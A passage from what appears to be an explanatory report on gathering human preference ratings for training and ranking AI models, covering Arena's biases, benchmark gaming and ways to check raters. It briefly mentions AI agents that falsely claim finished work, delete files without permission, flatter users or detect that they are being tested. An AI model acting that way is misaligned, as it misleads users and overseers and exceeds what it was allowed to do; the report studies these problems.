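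If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about 1.1 when k is 1 and about 2.5 when k is 5. At k = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference votes for the favourite 99.3% of the time.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose that about 5% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the other 95% get 0.02 from every other answer and nothing from A. At k = 5, the minority's near-certain votes for A exactly balance the majority's slight lean against it, so every comparison splits 50–50. A's average benefit is 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of every other answer, but a training method can't identify A because the votes are the same for all the answers.

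Both RLHF and direct preference optimisation can do worse than this limit. Without a cap on how far the trained model may move from the starting model, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda count. Its worst-case distortion is then at least about k when k is large, and at most the square of the limit above, or 6.4 at k = 5. With a cap, the worst case grows exponentially with k. One reason is that a single set of scores cannot fit all the votes of people who disagree, so the reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. The cap can then leave the trained model choosing between two answers that raters seldom compared.

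Gölz and colleagues found that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, always reaches the limit. It looks for a model whose answers would get at least half the votes against those of any other permitted model, instead of giving each answer a score.

These are constructed worst cases, and they don't show how much welfare ordinary training loses. The results also apply to Arena, which fits the same formula to its votes, so its top model could be less useful on average than one ranked below it. The ranking depends too on which pairs of models visitors see, and Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

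### Who votes, and on which prompts

Sincere votes also represent only the people who cast them. Suppose programmers prefer model A by 70 to 30 and everyone else prefers model B by 60 to 40. If programmers cast half the votes, A wins with 55%. But if programmers are only a tenth of the eventual users, A would get 43% in a vote of all users and lose.

Sites like Arena attract voters who differ from the general public. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that collects votes in French. It reports that the site's voters choose to take part and are more likely than most people to be interested in AI already. They may also come to test the models, typing short, simple prompts instead of bringing real work.

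Arena has a similar bias. Singh, Nan and colleagues point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that its users are disproportionately developers, which may favour puzzles, mathematics and questions like how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. About 20% of the nearly 200,000 prompts that Arena sent to the researchers' models between November 2024 and April 2025 were copies or close copies of others.

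The voters change over time as well. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that Arena stopped showing in 2023 was rated by a different mix of voters than one shown in 2025. The same voters' expectations may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses blind Arena votes on fixed versions of models to study how people's standards have risen.

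In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) examined about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked among the top five models overall but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. The researchers found a set of five rankings that together predicted more than 96% of the votes reasonably well. The single overall ranking did so for 21%.

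Moondra and colleagues also report that most decisive votes cancel out, because another voter chose the opposite winner between the same two models. They put the share at nearly two thirds in one place and 72% in another. Even the higher figure is compatible with quite clear results, since 72% of votes would cancel if every pair of models split its votes 64 to 36. The differences between languages are better evidence, since random groups of votes produced much smaller gaps between models than groups based on language did. But Moondra and colleagues made that comparison on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings, which makes rankings based on small groups look better than they are.

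### What PRISM adds

Arena doesn't publish who its voters are, so researchers can't tell how its ranking would change if different people voted. PRISM links each rating to a survey of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare rankings across groups. Kirk and colleagues used it to rank 21 models separately by group and by type of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Palm-2 dropped four places among people born in the United States, and Mistral-7b rose seven places among people born in Africa. Zephyr-7b did well when people discussed controversial subjects but not when they talked about whatever they liked, and Claude-2 did the reverse.

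Some of these changes are probably due to chance. In random samples of 100 people, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily, and several of the regional groups were not much larger. The groups also chose different subjects. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. But people disagreed even when they asked the same thing. In one cluster of prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and they differed in which answers they liked.

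GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and some small open models did better. Having different raters is only one possible reason. PRISM's questions were also more about values and less about programming, and its models were told to answer in 50 words or fewer.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They drew people from the US sample, picked the model with the highest average rating among them, and checked how the whole population and groups within it had rated that model. Larger samples usually chose better. Samples of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by samples of 100 people of both sexes. Compared with representative samples, samples of 100 white people chose models that the whole population rated slightly higher but people who were not white rated lower, a loss that the population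 average alone would not show.

In the US sample, people saw up to four answers at a time, and even the most popular model was their favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers, but whichever model a company chose, most people would have preferred another at least some of the time.

### Three roles for raters

Whether an unrepresentative vote matters depends on why the developer collects it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, meaning that the company agrees to follow their decision because of whom they represent.

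| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their ratings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own ratings | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether they agree with each other | Is this dose of a medicine correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Disagreement is part of the result | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? |
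| Authority | A random or representative group | Disagreement is expected | Should the model take a position on a political controversy? |

Popularity suits the third row best. The share of a representative sample that objects directly measures what a community finds offensive, and a developer should keep the percentage instead of only the majority's verdict. Popularity can also suit the fourth row, since people often accept a majority vote as a fair way to settle a dispute that has no agreed answer. But the voters then have to represent the public. Arena's visitors are self-selected, so a majority of them has no more right to decide how a model treats politics than any other large group of volunteers.

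Popularity doesn't matter when the goal is to match the developer's preferences. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they could have overruled all 40 contractors if they disagreed with them about an answer. When the goal is a correct answer, popularity helps only if raters are usually right. If a hundred raters have never heard of a drug, their shared opinion of an answer about it is less reliable than one pharmacist's.

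Most rating tasks mix these roles. One of the instructions for InstructGPT's contractors was to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it didn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or common opinion. Contractors may have chosen differently, which would lower agreement even among careful raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own raters and way of combining their answers.

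The raters' roles also affect who is to blame for the result. A company could pick the raters, write their instructions, remove those who disagreed, and then claim that the public chose the model's behaviour. The public would have had no real authority, so the company would still be responsible.

### When Arena's votes became a target

Companies advertise their Arena rankings, so they have a reason to build models that its voters will prefer. The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Meta announced that Maverick had ranked second on Arena, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank. The downloadable version was less wordy and ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

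Singh and colleagues published their audit of Arena later that month. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they had begun the study because they thought Arena was showing a Cohere model too rarely. The audit covered 243 models and two million votes. Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested ten versions of its own. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

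One way testing many versions can raise a score is through luck, since a company that publishes only its best result is partly picking the version with the most favourable errors. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. With errors that large, the best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of head-to-head votes, so luck alone has a small effect, but it can move a model up several places when scores are close.

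The second way is to find a version that voters actually prefer. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be luck too, but a company that chooses among different versions can end up with one that is particularly good at pleasing Arena's voters.

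Singh and colleagues then trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, using conversations from Arena for none, 30% or 70% of the training data. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
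| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that training on Arena data makes a model better at Arena-style questions but not better in general. They base the conclusion about general ability on one multiple-choice test, which would not reveal an improvement in everyday conversation. The models also learned by imitating example answers, without any reward based on votes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company trains directly on voters' choices.

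### Arena's reply

Arena accepted some of the recommendations and disputed most of the findings one by one.

- **Luck in private testing.** Singh and colleagues had simulated how much a company gains by testing many versions. They give the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this disappears as new votes arrive.
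- **The identical copies.** Arena said that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, so they were no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues had entered identical copies to show what a company can gain from exactly this kind of error.
- **Favouritism.** Arena said that any company could test as many versions as its system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues had seen no private tests by university labs and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Arena promised to say explicitly that anyone may test several versions, which suggests that the policy had not been clear.
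- **Open models.** Arena objected to the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave a figure of 40.9% for open models. The two sides were counting different things. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and models with downloadable weights but less openness another 29.7%. Together that is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.
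- **Training on Arena data.** Arena pointed out that the 500 prompts were a fixed test with an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to votes by people. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings closely match Arena's, but it remains indirect evidence.

Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, Arena said it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

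New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a score that was too high by chance will fall. But they can't correct for a model tuned to please voters, since new voters will like the same things earlier voters did. Arena holds that a real rise in score has to come from a real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The first claim is true by definition if "improvement" means becoming more popular with Arena's visitors. Separate evidence is needed to show that a more popular model is also more accurate, or better for people who never visit Arena.

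### What Arena measures now

Arena began in 2023 as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that it raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Voting is still free, and Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month. It sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform, based on visitors' feedback. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes its $100 million in annualised revenue to this service. Some of Arena's customers therefore make the models that it ranks. This doesn't show that the rankings favour them, but it makes public rules about testing more important than when Arena was a research project.

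Visitors can now have models write programs and build whole projects before comparing the results. Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which covers taking actions the user didn't request, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". In the preliminary ranking, OpenAI's models took several of the top places, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

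The new ranking addresses a weakness of ranking by popularity. A user who believes a model's false claim that the work is finished may well vote for that model. An agent that deletes files without permission may also produce the better-looking project. IT之家 reports that Arena justified the change by saying fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested.

### The case for popularity

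Users may be the best judges of taste, tone and usefulness. If someone asks for a birthday poem for a brother and laughs at one of the two results, no expert can tell them the other was funnier. Someone who wants a recipe for tonight knows how much time they have and what is in the fridge. The alternative is to rely on the taste of designers, experts or an AI judge, but they also disagree and have their own biases. Users also bring new questions every day, while a fixed test keeps the same ones.

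Voters also care about accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They had an AI model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much accuracy and 13 features of length, layout and tone affected the votes. Accuracy had the largest effect. The AI model may miss some of the same errors as voters do, but the result still makes it unlikely that Arena's voters respond only to style.

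The same study found that people's tastes differ a great deal, including how much they value accuracy. The researchers used their estimates to simulate choosing among answers from ten models. They compared each method with always giving the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average.

| What the system knows when it chooses | Predicted win rate against the best single model |
|---|---|
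| The prompt | 54% |
| The user's tastes | 55% |
| Both | 65% |

When the system had information about both, the model it chose most often supplied only 29% of the answers. The models it chose also averaged lower on standard benchmarks than Gemini 2.5 Pro (63 against 70), so the model that does best on tests is often not the one a particular person would like most. Giving Gemini information about the user's tastes worked about as well, with a predicted win rate of 68% on a smaller set of prompts, though much of that gain came from adding links for people who like them.

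These win rates are predictions from a statistical model of past votes, and nobody has confirmed them with live users. The 65% also depends on having perfect information about each person's tastes. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that learning those tastes from 40 votes per person would provide 58% of the extra benefit of accounting for the user as well as the prompt. Most Arena visitors cast far fewer than 40 votes, but a regular chatbot user could easily cast that many.

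This is the strongest defence of asking users, but it is a weaker defence of following the majority. In the first example, the 40 people who would lose five units from A were just as good at judging their own interests as the 60 who would gain one. A single model has to give everyone the same answer, and the majority vote selects A. Compared with giving everyone B, giving everyone A lowers total welfare by 140 units, while giving A to the 60 and B to the 40 would raise it by 60. A system that did this would need to know only which answer each person preferred, not how strongly they preferred it.

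Personalisation is risky because a system that learns each person's tastes can also learn what kind of flattery they like, and GPT-4o showed how popular flattery can be. Personalisation also doesn't help with questions where the user's preference doesn't determine the right answer, such as what dose of a medicine to take.

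## Ways to get better judgements from ordinary raters

Few companies want to do without ordinary raters, who are cheap, numerous and often the best judges of their own tastes. To get better judgements from them, a company can change how it checks and pays them, how it counts their votes and what it asks. Several of these methods come from older labelling work, such as sorting photographs, where careful people nearly always give the same answer. The methods work less well on preference ratings, because many pairs have no single right answer and raters often err in the same direction.

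### Questions with known answers

To catch raters who click without reading, a buyer can mix a few comparisons with known answers into their work, then drop raters who get them wrong or pay them less. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for such questions. The answer must be clear, because even a careful rater can fail a question on which people are evenly split. The question must also look like the others, because raters who can spot it will save their effort for it.

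The researchers used a reward model to find suitable pairs, keeping those where its predicted vote was furthest from 50–50. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest having experts remove the remaining bad pairs.

They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and asked each to pick the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks. Half the participants saw these unmarked, and the other half saw them with an instruction on which answer to select. Anyone who passed both checks earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

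People who passed the unmarked checks chose correctly on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed at least one. With the marked checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Both kinds of check picked out better raters. The gap was larger with the unmarked checks (11 points versus 7), but with 45 people per version and seven pairs each, that difference could easily be chance. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people who pass are any better at close comparisons.

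The main burden is preparing enough questions. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

Choosing the questions with a reward model also risks passing the model's biases on to raters. If the model has learned to favour long answers, the "right" answer in some of its most confident pairs will merely be the longer one, and the buyer will be paying raters to share that bias. An expert could instead write checks that pair a polished answer containing a known mistake with a plain, correct one. These take longer to prepare, but they test whether raters put correctness ahead of style.

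### Repeated items

Another way to check a rater is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many checks this takes. In their model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Then

agreement with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2

where c is 1 if every pair has an obvious winner and close to 0 if opinion is evenly divided on most of them.

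If careful raters and experts both split 70 to 30 on every pair, a rater who is always careful would agree with the expert 58% of the time. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs would agree 56.4% of the time. It would take about 3,800 checks for this 1.6-point gap to equal two standard errors.

Real datasets contain more clear-cut pairs than that, but the best possible test still needed 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of the four datasets the researchers examined. That test also assumes the buyer already knows how careful people would split on each pair. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, a company that can afford so many expert checks could have the experts do much of the rating.

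The researchers recommend showing raters some of their own pairs twice, which is also one of the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues proposed. Differences of opinion between people then no longer matter:

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. With δ at 0.02, the always-careful rater repeats 99% of choices and the other rater repeats 89%. About 40 repeats are enough to tell them apart, which adds 4% to the work of collecting 1,000 ratings. Careful people may be less consistent than that on close pairs. If they change 15% of their choices, about 140 repeats are needed, which is still far below 3,800.

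These results come from calculations and simulations, not from people who rated pairs twice. They also depend on the assumption that careless raters guess at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it will repeat every choice and get a perfect score.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions alter people's judgements while they are rating. Repeating items throughout a session could reveal such changes in an individual rater. But if the same conditions push many raters in the same direction, they create a systematic bias.

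### Paying for consistency

*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares two ways of linking pay to these checks. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra sum to everyone above a threshold, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. The researchers compared both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each rater is. The shortfall from that ideal shrinks with the number of checks n, in proportion to

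1/√(n log n) for a bonus, and 1/n for linear pay

Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with linear pay, and no contract improves faster than linear pay. A bonus does worse because extra care raises a rater's pay only near the threshold, so a rater comfortably above it can take less care until there is a real risk of missing the bonus. If raters don't mind risk, the shortfall disappears even with few checks, because only their average pay matters to them.

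The theorems assume that raters weigh pay against effort, and nobody in this work tested the contracts on paid raters. Paying for consistency could also backfire, because the easiest way to be consistent is to follow a simple rule such as "choose the longer one". The contract then rewards a habit that repeated items can't detect.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Instead of removing weak raters, a developer can count their votes for less. This needs an estimate of how accurate each person is, and it is possible to get one without knowing any of the right answers. If two raters make independent errors and are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, then

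2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Suppose Rosa and Sam agree on 74% of pairs, Rosa and Tariq on 58%, and Sam and Tariq on 56%. If all three are right more often than not, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Rosa, 80% for Sam and 60% for Tariq.

The best vote gives each person a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the person's accuracy. The weights are 2.2 for Rosa, 1.4 for Sam and 0.4 for Tariq. When Sam and Tariq both vote against Rosa, their combined weight is 1.8, so Rosa's answer wins. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a simple majority of the three.

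The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, does this for larger groups and more kinds of label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two steps. The first estimates the probability of each possible answer from the votes and the current estimates of the raters' error rates. The second re-estimates those error rates by comparing each rater's votes with the probabilities. The steps repeat until the estimates converge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes later methods that extended the idea to items of varying difficulty and to noisy pairwise choices. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for pairwise choices, gives each rater a separate error rate within the Bradley–Terry formula.

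The gains in tests are mostly modest:

- *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated raters to sort products, with three to seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did, but only 3.0–3.5 points more often when no simulated rater was hostile.
- Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people judging the movements of a walking robot. Their weights, calculated from how the raters' votes varied together, beat majority vote in about 90% of crowds, mostly by up to four points. The gain was larger when raters differed more in accuracy.
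- Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, weighted real Arena voters. This improved the prediction of votes from 0.749 to 0.758 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Weighting also reduced the amount of usable data in the Arena test. The researchers started with 33,000 conversations from about 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 voters had cast at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes to analyse. Chhan and colleagues needed every rater to judge every pair, whereas developers often buy a single vote per pair, and many public datasets don't record who cast each vote.

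In simulations where some voters reversed their choices or voted at random, the weighting in *am-ELO* cut the resulting changes in rank by about 70% and identified most of the disruptive voters. Coordinated voting can shift open rankings, and the sites that run them have added defences against it.

#### When most raters share a bias

Now suppose that Sam and Tariq don't read the answers and always choose the longer one, which is the better answer in 60% of pairs. Rosa still reads carefully and is right 90% of the time, regardless of length. Sam and Tariq agree on every pair, and each agrees with Rosa on 58%. Putting those figures into the same formula gives

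| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 90% | 58% |
| Sam | 60% | 100% |
| Tariq | 60% | 100% |

The weighted vote now ignores Rosa, the only careful rater. A majority vote would give the same result, since Sam and Tariq outvote her, but the weighting adds false confidence in it. In a larger crowd, weighting could also let a minority with a shared habit outvote a narrow majority of careful raters, whose independent mistakes make them look less reliable.

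The formula fits equally well if every voter's accuracy is reversed, so that 90% becomes 10%. *am-ELO* avoids this ambiguity by assuming that most voters are responsible. When the researchers removed that assumption and ran the calculation five times, two runs produced one ranking and three produced the reverse.

Agreement patterns can still help identify groups of raters. In one simulation by Chhan and colleagues, 11 raters wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups without any prior information that they existed. But agreement patterns can't show whether a minority has different tastes or better information. *CARE* (2026) instead drops the assumption that errors are independent and models factors, such as length, that affect all the judges at once.

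### Asking for reasons and criteria

A plain vote doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. Asking separate questions about helpfulness and safety raised agreement in one earlier project, but in another, separate ratings didn't help crowd raters notice factual errors. Raters' confidence scores were also of limited use in OpenAI's summarisation work, where removing low-confidence choices made the reward model worse.

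For OpenAI's *CoVal* project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked the crowd to write the criteria for judging answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries saw up to 20 prompts each, on subjects where values matter, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

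The full version of the dataset keeps all of them, including ones that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. To score an answer with the full version, an AI model or a person has to decide which criteria it meets. Each one then adds

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion adds 12 points if 16 people rated it 6 on average, and 6 points if only one person rated it 6. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible score for that prompt.

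To test the scores, 982 people, some of whom had helped write the criteria, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores put 75–76% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking. The scores therefore give some indication of what a group wants but are a weak guide to any one person's choice, partly because people disagree.

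Criteria have an advantage over votes because a developer can read them and reject some. In one example, the crowd wanted a parent to express unconditional love when talking to a child about being gay. A developer who thinks this goes beyond the model's role can delete that criterion and see whether the ranking changes.

People can still leave out their real reasons, and the six ready-made criteria may have suggested ideas to them. The short version favours the majority's views, and AI models helped decide which criteria to discard. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a model trained on the scores could learn to write long, checklist-style answers. They present CoVal mainly as a way to study disagreement. Its prompts concern values more than facts, so the test doesn't show whether writing criteria helps people catch mistakes.

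*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and AI models labelled preferences together, gives another reason to state criteria. Even trained raters found many pairs ambiguous, and reward models trained on a mix of pairs that reflected opposite preferences tended to learn accidental patterns such as text formatting. Writing down what the preference in each pair depended on improved the AI labels and could also help avoid conflicting preferences in the data.

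### Voting after using the result

Some faults appear only when people use what the model made. A game can look finished in a screenshot but freeze when the player reaches the second level. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes from the part of Arena where two anonymous models each build a website from the visitor's prompt. They kept only votes from visitors who had used the sites for one to ten minutes, and removed ties, sites that failed to build and pairs with nearly identical code.

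Requiring raters to try something before they vote on it gives them more information, so it can reduce a bias towards things that only look good. It adds a minute or more to each vote and discards the votes of visitors who leave sooner. The researchers didn't compare the votes they kept with the ones they discarded, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A minute is also too short to discover that a site loses customers' orders or leaks their passwords.

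They tested whether AI judges benefit from using the sites. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the visitors' votes 65.6% of the time when it was given only the code, 67.6% when it was given the code and a screenshot, and 69.1% when it was also given a record of an AI agent clicking through each site. A second AI judge showed no clear improvement. On a separate set of games, where people had checked whether 412 requested features worked, using the game raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6%.

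Reward models trained only on code tend to score longer code higher. Chi and colleagues trained one reward model on code and another only on records of the sites in use, so the second couldn't reward code length directly. They then trained a website-building model with each. With the second reward model, code length grew 35.7% less and the rate of failed builds was 7.2 percentage points lower, while the websites were of similar quality.

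### Sending pairs to experts

Experts cost too much to judge everything, so a developer might send them only the pairs on which two crowd raters disagree. If each rater is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 27% of pairs, and about 96% of the labels they agree on are correct. If experts then judge every disputed pair correctly, fewer than 3% of all labels end up wrong.

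The result is very different in the earlier example of shared bias, where both raters always choose the wrong answer on a fifth of pairs. They still disagree on 27% of pairs, so the experts cost the same. But only 68% of the labels they agree on are correct, and 24% of all labels remain wrong after expert review. Experts never see the pairs that fool both raters, because they review only disagreements. Having an expert check 100 randomly chosen pairs on which the raters agree would be enough to reveal the problem.

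Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) show in *JABER* how collecting more opinions can make this worse. Suppose a label is 60% likely to be right, and an unbiased reviewer approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. After three approvals, the usual calculation gives a 99% probability that the label is right. If all three reviewers approved because the chosen answer was longer, the probability should still be 60%.

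One method tracks the probability that a label is wrong together with the probability that a shared bias is present. It uses these to decide whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a fresh label, send the item to a final judge, or give up. In simulations where shared bias made reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. The method needs good estimates of how the biases affect reviewers, which a company would have only if it already knew a good deal about its problem.

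#### Expert leaderboards

Surge AI, whose audit of Arena votes appears above, launched a rival leaderboard called Antidote in 2026. Its raters are professionals who judge answers in their own fields, such as lawyers on legal reasoning. They can spend hours on one answer, checking citations and running code. They use prompts that they sent to a chatbot weeks earlier, and they often know how the problem turned out.

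That design deals with several faults of quick public votes. In one of Surge's examples, an answer about dopamine cited real medical papers that had nothing to do with its claims, and the experts noticed because they opened the links. Knowing the outcome also helps, to a limited extent. A programmer who has fixed a bug can recognise an answer that names the right cause, but hasn't tried the different fix another model proposes.

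Surge sells expert ratings, so Antidote is also an advertisement for its business. Antidote's launch post doesn't report how often the experts agree with each other. It also doesn't test whether their choices predict what people are glad of a month later, which is what Surge says the leaderboard measures.

Experts can also disagree with each other, as they did on about half of MultiPref's comparisons, and their votes are scarce. *Ideation Arena* (2026), an academic leaderboard on which experts compare research ideas written by models, had so few votes per pair of models that it resampled them 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each score.

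### AI judges and AI critics

An AI judge doesn't get bored and can read every word, so it is a cheap way to reduce careless errors. But according to *CARE*, AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, answers that appeal to authority, and their own writing. Crowd raters also favour longer answers, so adding an AI judge's vote to theirs would partly repeat that bias.

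*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and counts how often the AI matches the remaining raters at least as well as that person did. This is a fair test of whether the AI reproduces human opinion, but not of whether it is accurate, because it can pass by making the same mistakes as the raters.

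AI judges can also give a false sense of precision. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) used them to predict how Arena voters would score a new model. The researchers treated each of 20 models in turn as new and calibrated the judges with human votes on the other 19. The 95% intervals should have contained the score from human votes for about 19 of the 20 models, but they contained it for 14.

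A developer with some answers known to be right can use them to correct AI judges or to choose between the judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that adjusting the confidence of a whole panel of judges usually works better than keeping only the most accurate ones.

An AI critic points out possible errors, and a person then makes the decision. In the earlier example, raters who caught only 20% of errors gave the polished wrong answer 64% of the vote. If a critic helps them catch 50%, the wrong answer gets 40% and loses.

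A critic model's objections help only if raters can tell real errors from invented ones. A critic that confidently objects to correct answers could make raters' judgements worse, and one built from the same model that wrote the answer may miss that model's mistakes. Asking the critic to quote the source or show a failing test gives raters something to check. An earlier study of AI explanations found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw an answer's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

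### Random error and systematic bias

Comparing raters with each other, or with their own earlier ratings, mainly reduces random error. Reducing systematic bias requires information the raters didn't have, such as an expert's knowledge or experience using the product.

| Remedy | Effect on random error | Effect on systematic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer checks | Reduce it | Reduce it only if the checks include attractive wrong answers |
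| Repeated items and pay for consistency | Reduce it | None, and may reward simple rules |
| Reliability weighting | Reduces it if each pair has several votes | None, and may strengthen a bias that most raters share |
| Written criteria | Little evidence | Expose some biases, which the developer can then remove |
| Use before voting | Little evidence | Probably reduces it for faults that appear in use |
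| Experts on disputed pairs | Reduce it | Little, unless experts also see pairs that nobody disputed |
| AI judges | Reduce careless errors | Replace human biases with AI ones, which partly overlap |
| AI critics | May reduce it | Reduce it if they find real errors that raters miss |

Arena's style control also targets systematic bias, but only in features that someone has thought to measure.

Collecting more ratings can make up for the errors in the first column, so a check that removes them is worth paying for only if it costs less than the extra ratings. If 10% of choices are random slips, for example, the buyer would need 56% more ratings to make up for them. The errors in the second column remain however many ratings the buyer collects. If most raters prefer a polished wrong answer, the buyer has to show them the mistake or ask someone who can see it.
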